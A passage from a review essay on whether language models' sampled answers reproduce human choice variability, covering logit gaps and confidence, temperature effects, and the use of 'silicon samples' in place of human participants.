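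The pattern also appeared when the model had to recall the evidence from memory. Qwen judged which of two cities had more people in 50,000 comparisons and was right only 62% of the time. The ratio of the populations predicted its individual choices poorly, presumably because the model knows some cities much better than others. Yet as the ratio rose, the gap again grew on right answers and shrank on wrong ones. A question's difficulty for the model can therefore differ from what a measure such as the population ratio suggests, which is a reason to measure its difficulty for people separately too.

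When the questions were about blurred pictures of several objects, such as whether two groups were equal in number, answers with a larger gap were still more likely to be right. But the gap on wrong answers did not shrink as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because nobody knows how blur affects the evidence a model uses in such a task. That is reasonable, but it means that the folded X can support their theory when it appears on simple tasks, while its absence on complex tasks can't count against the theory.

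They also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. After Qwen had judged the contrast, they told it to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withheld 88% of its answers, although 91% of those were correct. This was far too cautious by the standard it was given, but 99.95% of the answers it did give were right. On 92% of trials, its decisions matched those of a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest gaps. Two rules that withhold the same share at random matched its decisions on about 78% of trials.

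### Where the noise enters

Sampling noise cannot replace the internal noise that this theory requires. When the software draws the less likely of two one-token answers, the network's logits still favour the other answer by the same amount. In people, according to the theory, internal noise affects the evidence itself, so it causes both the mistaken choice and the low confidence.

A reasoning trace makes the two cases more alike, because the final gap can differ between runs of the same question. For Gemini Flash 3, Kumaran and colleagues cut off the reasoning after 90% of its length and measured the gap there, because it becomes extreme once the model has stated its answer. Running the same image many times, with different traces, would show whether runs that end in a mistake also have smaller gaps.

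Some human "noise" may also be more like the varied images than like a random draw. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) found choices that even flexible neural networks could not fully predict, but warns that this does not prove the choices were irreducibly random, because attention, boredom or small movements might have influenced them. If an experimenter could hold all of these fixed, a person might repeat the same answer too.

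### Risky choices and repeated answers

The human experiments on stochastic choice mostly used gambles, so the natural comparison would use them too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave three basic pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. It varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the odds were stated or had to be inferred from a list of past payoffs. The models answered each version ten times at a temperature of 1. Ge and colleagues then correlated the share of a model's answers that favoured one gamble with the share of people who chose it.

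Among the leading commercial models and DeepSeek's, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. Models trained to reason were less like people and much more like a chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff, with which they had correlations of 0.86 to 1. People had a correlation of only 0.14 with that chooser. Ge and colleagues suggest that this is because the gambles they selected were ones on which people tend to choose differently from it.

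The models' answers were also more concentrated on one option than people's were. Ge and colleagues pooled the answers of all 360 people, so this doesn't show that each person is less consistent than a model. They also fitted a model of human choice to decisions with stated odds. For losses, people's estimated sensitivity to value was close to zero, which would happen if each person chose at random, but also if the population were evenly divided between opposite preferences.

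Other work on gambles also pools people's choices. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) scores a model's predictions against the proportion of people who chose each option. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) measures how much of the variation in human choices a model can explain. For one large collection of gambles, a neural network trained on those choices explained 62% of that variation. Predicting which gamble is popular is different from varying as an individual chooser does.

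None of these studies compares a model's choice probabilities with repeated choices by the same person, and no such study of risky choice has been found. The closest is *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), which uses repeated answers about risk to test the financial advice that models give. In an American survey, 3,712 people rated their willingness to take financial risks on a four-level scale in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% changed their answer. The financial crisis happened in between, so some of them had probably changed their minds for good reason.

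Agranov and Ortoleva's gambles would suit a proper comparison because we know how often people switched on each pair. On the hard pair with 10 or 90 tokens on one side, 45% of people gave at least two different answers when the three repetitions came in a row. A model answering in one output token at a temperature of 1 would switch equally often if the gap between its two answers' logits were about 1.5. On the easy pair where 1% of people switched, the gap would have to be nearly 6. An experimenter could read the gaps for all seven pairs and check whether they are smaller where people switched more. The test would also need the intermediate pairs that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added, to separate difficulty from closeness in value.

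### Matching choices without a matching mechanism

Even if a model and a person varied on the same questions, they might do so for different reasons. The model might have learned from its training text which questions people argue about, without weighing the options as they do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gives a detailed example of similar choices made for different reasons.

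The study starts from a theory by Bordalo and colleagues about how context affects people's purchases. Someone choosing between a standard and a premium jar of jam compares the extra quality with the extra price. She gives more weight to quality if she thinks of the jam as a treat, and more weight to price if she thinks of it as a staple.

If the premium jar is 10 units better and 12 units more expensive, and both weights are 1, it is worth 2 units less than the standard jar, so she buys the standard one. If thinking of a treat then halves the weight on price, the premium jar is worth 10 − 6 = 4 units more. But it is also worth 4 units more to a chooser who adds a bonus of 6 to anything premium. We can tell the two choosers apart by doubling the price difference to 24. The premium jar is then worth 2 units less than the standard jar to the first chooser and 8 units less to the second.

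Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test on 12 models, using 140,000 shopping questions. Some questions described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as routine. Every model chose premium products more often for treats and upgrades, and the average model did so more than twice as often, which matches human behaviour. For ten models whose logits were available, they also measured how strongly the choices responded to small changes in price and quality.

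The agreement broke down here, with both weights moving in the direction the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. In 12%, both moved the wrong way, and in the other 62% only one moved as predicted. If each weight had moved up or down at random, 25% of the combinations would have fitted the theory. All the models still preferred lower prices and higher quality throughout, so they were not choosing haphazardly.

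Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from people's. They did not ask people the same questions, so the conclusion depends on the theory being right about how people would have answered. The more general point doesn't depend on that. In the jam example, both choosers pick the same jar, and you can only tell them apart by asking further questions.

Sun and colleagues found that context shifted the logit gap most when the gap had been small without any context, meaning that the choice was close. We would expect context to affect the share of premium choices most when the choice is close, because a small shift can reverse only a close choice. But the softmax rule does not require the shift itself to be larger for close choices. People, too, are more easily influenced by context when they are unsure. However, Sun and colleagues asked each question once, mostly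 at temperature zero, and measured difficulty by the model's own logits. Their result shows which choices a change of context can alter, but not whether repeated answers would vary on the choices that people find hard.

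## Repeated samples used in place of many people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model answer in their place. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual prompt, which gives the model a person or group to imitate, such as American women over 40, followed by a stimulus, such as a short story, and a questionnaire. The researcher runs the prompt once for each participant the study needs, then analyses the answers as if each came from a different person. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) lists names for these answers, including "silicon samples" and "simulated participants".

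If every simulated participant gets the same prompt, their answers differ only because of random sampling. The variability among answers to one prompt then replaces the variability between people.

### What a pooled share leaves out

Suppose 60% of a population always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. A single chooser who picks A 60% of the time produces the same overall share of A choices. As with the earlier 70–30 split, researchers can distinguish the two cases only by asking each person the same question repeatedly. The table compares the first population with one in which everyone picks A 60% of the time, independently on each occasion.

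| Population | A all five times | B all five times | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 8% | 1% | 91% |

Real populations probably fall between these extremes, since Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects often switched on hard pairs but hardly ever on easy ones.

The distinction matters when a researcher wants to know more than the share. In the first population, a person's answer today predicts her answer tomorrow and may also predict her views on related questions. Model samples from separate conversations with the same prompt are not linked in this way. If a researcher labels the seventeenth answer to each question "participant 17", those answers are no more closely related than any others.

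Drawing more samples from a model only gives a more precise estimate of the model's own probabilities, without adding people to the sample. *CogGym* checked this with Gemma 4 26B by increasing the number of runs per question from 5 to 50. The model's average answers explained 49% of the variation in people's average answers with 5 runs and 48% with 50.

### Widening the answers with temperature

Sampled answers usually vary less than people's, and raising the temperature is an obvious way to increase their variety. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, tested this with word associations, in which people say the first words that a cue brings to mind. They took 490 English cues that had each been answered by about 100 people, and gave each cue 100 times to three open-weight models. They counted the different first responses to each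 cue and measured how typical those responses were. A response's typicality score is how many standard deviations its popularity among people is above the average for all the responses people gave to that cue.

People gave an average of 38.4 different first responses per cue, with a typicality of 1.67.

| Model | Different responses, T = 1 | Different responses, T = 2 | Typicality, T = 1 | Typicality, T = 2 |
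|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

The less a model's responses varied, the more typical they were. For the cue "beach", 47% of people said "sand", while Qwen produced it in all 100 samples at a temperature of 1. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical participant who always gives the most common answer. They suggest that larger models tend to behave this way, but they compared one large model with two smaller ones, so the pattern could easily be due to other differences between the models.

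At a temperature of 2, Mistral's count of 33.8 was close to the human one, but many of the words were different. Mistral gave fewer responses per cue than people did, yet it used more different words across all the cues (9,749 compared with 9,175), and its typicality was much lower. The higher temperature raised the count partly by adding words that few or no people would say. At a temperature of 1, Mistral's typicality was nearly human, but it gave fewer than half as many different responses. None of the settings matched people on both measures.

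Temperature may also have almost no effect, as it did for Qwen. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) studies how the words "even" and "only" change what a sentence implies. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor cook, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. In the study, 108 people rated the ability of the person in such sentences from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated each of the 60 sentences 80 times at a temperature of 1, in four layouts of the rating scale.

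| Source | Average rating, "even" | Average rating, "only" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.07 | 4.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 5.00 |

All 2,400 of Llama's ratings for "only" sentences were 5. When Brousse and Radpour tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, the ratings hardly changed.

The likely reason is that Llama's logit gaps are so large that halving them, as a temperature of 2 does, makes little difference. Suppose the logit for a rating of 5 is 12 higher than the logit for each of the other four ratings. At a temperature of 2, the model still answers 5 in 99% of samples. Lowering that to 70% would take a temperature of about 5.4, if we ignore tokens that aren't ratings. The average rating would then be 4.25, close to the human average of 4.31. But each of the other ratings would come up 7.5% of the time, so the model would rate Mike's ability very low (1) as often as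 fairly high (4). We would expect people who don't answer 5 to choose 4 much more often than 1.

Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between model runs is noise around one fixed judgment, whereas variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. Their data fit the first claim. The second is plausible, but they don't report asking anyone to rate the same sentence twice, so some of the variation between people could also be noise.

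Temperature helped more in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which used eleven models to rerun nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. The models often reproduced the effects found in people, and the largest Qwen model did so in seven of the nine. However, the distributions of the models' answers matched those of people much less closely.

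Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the answers in one set must change to match the other set. If three people order 5, 10 and 15 crates and a model orders 10 every time, the averages are equal but the distance is 3.3 crates. For Llama 3.3 70B, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments.

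Zhang and colleagues then tried temperatures from 0.5 to 4 on Qwen 2.5 32B, and the distance to the human answers generally fell as the temperature rose. But above 1.5, the model often failed to give usable numbers, even with three attempts at each question. They left the incomplete runs out of the comparison, so the results at high temperatures describe only completed runs.

The best setting also varied between experiments. In one on pricing contracts, the 32-billion-parameter model needed a temperature of 3 to come as close to people as the 72-billion-parameter model did. In one on auctions, it needed 3.5 or 4. Adjusting temperature and truncation together reduced the distance between the model's answers and the human ones by 12% to 76%, but Zhang and colleagues found the best settings by comparing the two sets of answers. A researcher planning a new experiment would have no human answers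 to compare with, and these results suggest that a setting from another experiment may not work.

### The same spread from different causes

Model and human answers could have the same distribution but vary for different reasons. Suppose one shopkeeper in a town orders 5 crates every day, another orders 10 and a third orders 15. In a second town, three shopkeepers each pick 5, 10 or 15 independently at random every morning. The pooled orders have the same long-run distribution in both towns, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero. But the first town's supplier delivers exactly 30 crates a day, while the second town's must be ready for 15 to 45. A simulation that matched the spread of orders by raising the temperature could therefore badly mislead a supplier about how much stock to keep.

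In experiments with many rounds, part of the spread in human choices comes from people reacting to earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to score the reasoning that Llama 3.3 70B wrote before each decision. In many of the experiments, simulated participants whose reasoning justified repeating the same action under uncertainty were further from the human distribution. People tended to keep adjusting after good and bad rounds, sometimes when it didn't help them. A higher temperature would reduce the repetition, but the added changes would be random rather than reactions to the previous round.

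A more natural way to imitate differences between people is to describe them in the prompt. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, created 40 simulated sellers for each of three models and gave each seller the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. The sellers set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, in each of 60 auctions.

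| Source | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The models' prices varied at most half as much as people's. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, the price sequences correlated above 0.99 with those from the first run, and results were consistent at temperatures from 0 to 1. The models' profits were similar to people's, so a researcher who looked only at profit would have missed the difference in behaviour.

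Short profiles may leave out most of what makes people differ. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) used profiles containing age, sex and political position. It notes that a deterministic model must give the same answer to the same question for everyone with the same profile. Real people who share all three traits often disagree.

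Using several models doesn't necessarily help either. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) compared models with 106 people who had named as many words beginning with F as they could in a minute. Each prompt gave one participant's age, years of education and number of correct words. The people produced about 1,790 words in total, as did each model in the table.

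| Source | Different words | Words from only one participant |
|---|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 137 | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 62 | 8 |

Qiu and colleagues then built mixed groups by drawing each simulated participant's answer from one of up to 33 model set-ups. Across 1,000 such groups, the number of different words averaged 179 and never exceeded 214, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. The models' vocabularies overlapped too much. For an average pair, 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the overlap to similar training data and designs.

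Researchers can also ask a model to write out how it expects people's answers to be distributed. *CogGym* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's written distributions were much closer to the human distribution than samples of ten answers were. On experiments presented as text, the median distance from the human distribution was 0.11 for the written distributions and 0.29 for the samples, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution much better than it could sample from one. But a model could accurately predict how people's answers differ even if its own answers never varied.

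### When only the average matters

Many studies don't need a realistic spread of answers. A campaign that wants to know which of two messages persuades more people needs only the difference between two averages. The best evidence for simulated participants concerns such differences. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate answers under each condition and compared the averages. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

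Memorized results probably don't explain all of this success. The later version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, points out that GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies were published.

A difference between averages is easier to get right than a distribution. If the simulated answers are half a point too high in both conditions, the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the predictions, since doubling every predicted effect would leave it at 0.85. In the ratings of "even" and "only" sentences, for example, Llama got the direction right, but its difference was 3.6 points and people's was 2.2.

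A narrow spread can still distort tests of statistical significance. Suppose the averages of two groups of 100 differ by 2 units. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 and could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation is only 5, the standard error is 0.7 and the same difference is significant at the 1% level. Zhang and colleagues used that level to decide whether a model had reproduced an effect, with as many simulated observations as in the human study. Some of the models' successes may therefore be partly due to answers that varied too little.

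We can express the accuracy of a model's average as the number of people whose average would be equally accurate. The average of n people's answers has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. If a model's average is wrong by b, its squared error stays at b² however many samples the researcher draws. The two errors are equal when n = σ²/b². With a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that is wrong by 0.2 points is as accurate as the average of 25 people, so using it could save money in a pilot study. Llama's average ratings were wrong by about 0.7 points for both kinds of sentence, so with the same standard deviation they were about as accurate as the average of two people.

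Calibration could improve a model's estimates. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes checking and correcting the estimates with human participants, then using the model to estimate many further averages. According to the paper, this method still requires human data and does not validate the simulation of individuals. For "even" and "only", a researcher could divide Llama's differences by about 1.6 to match the size of the human differences, but would need human ratings to find that number.
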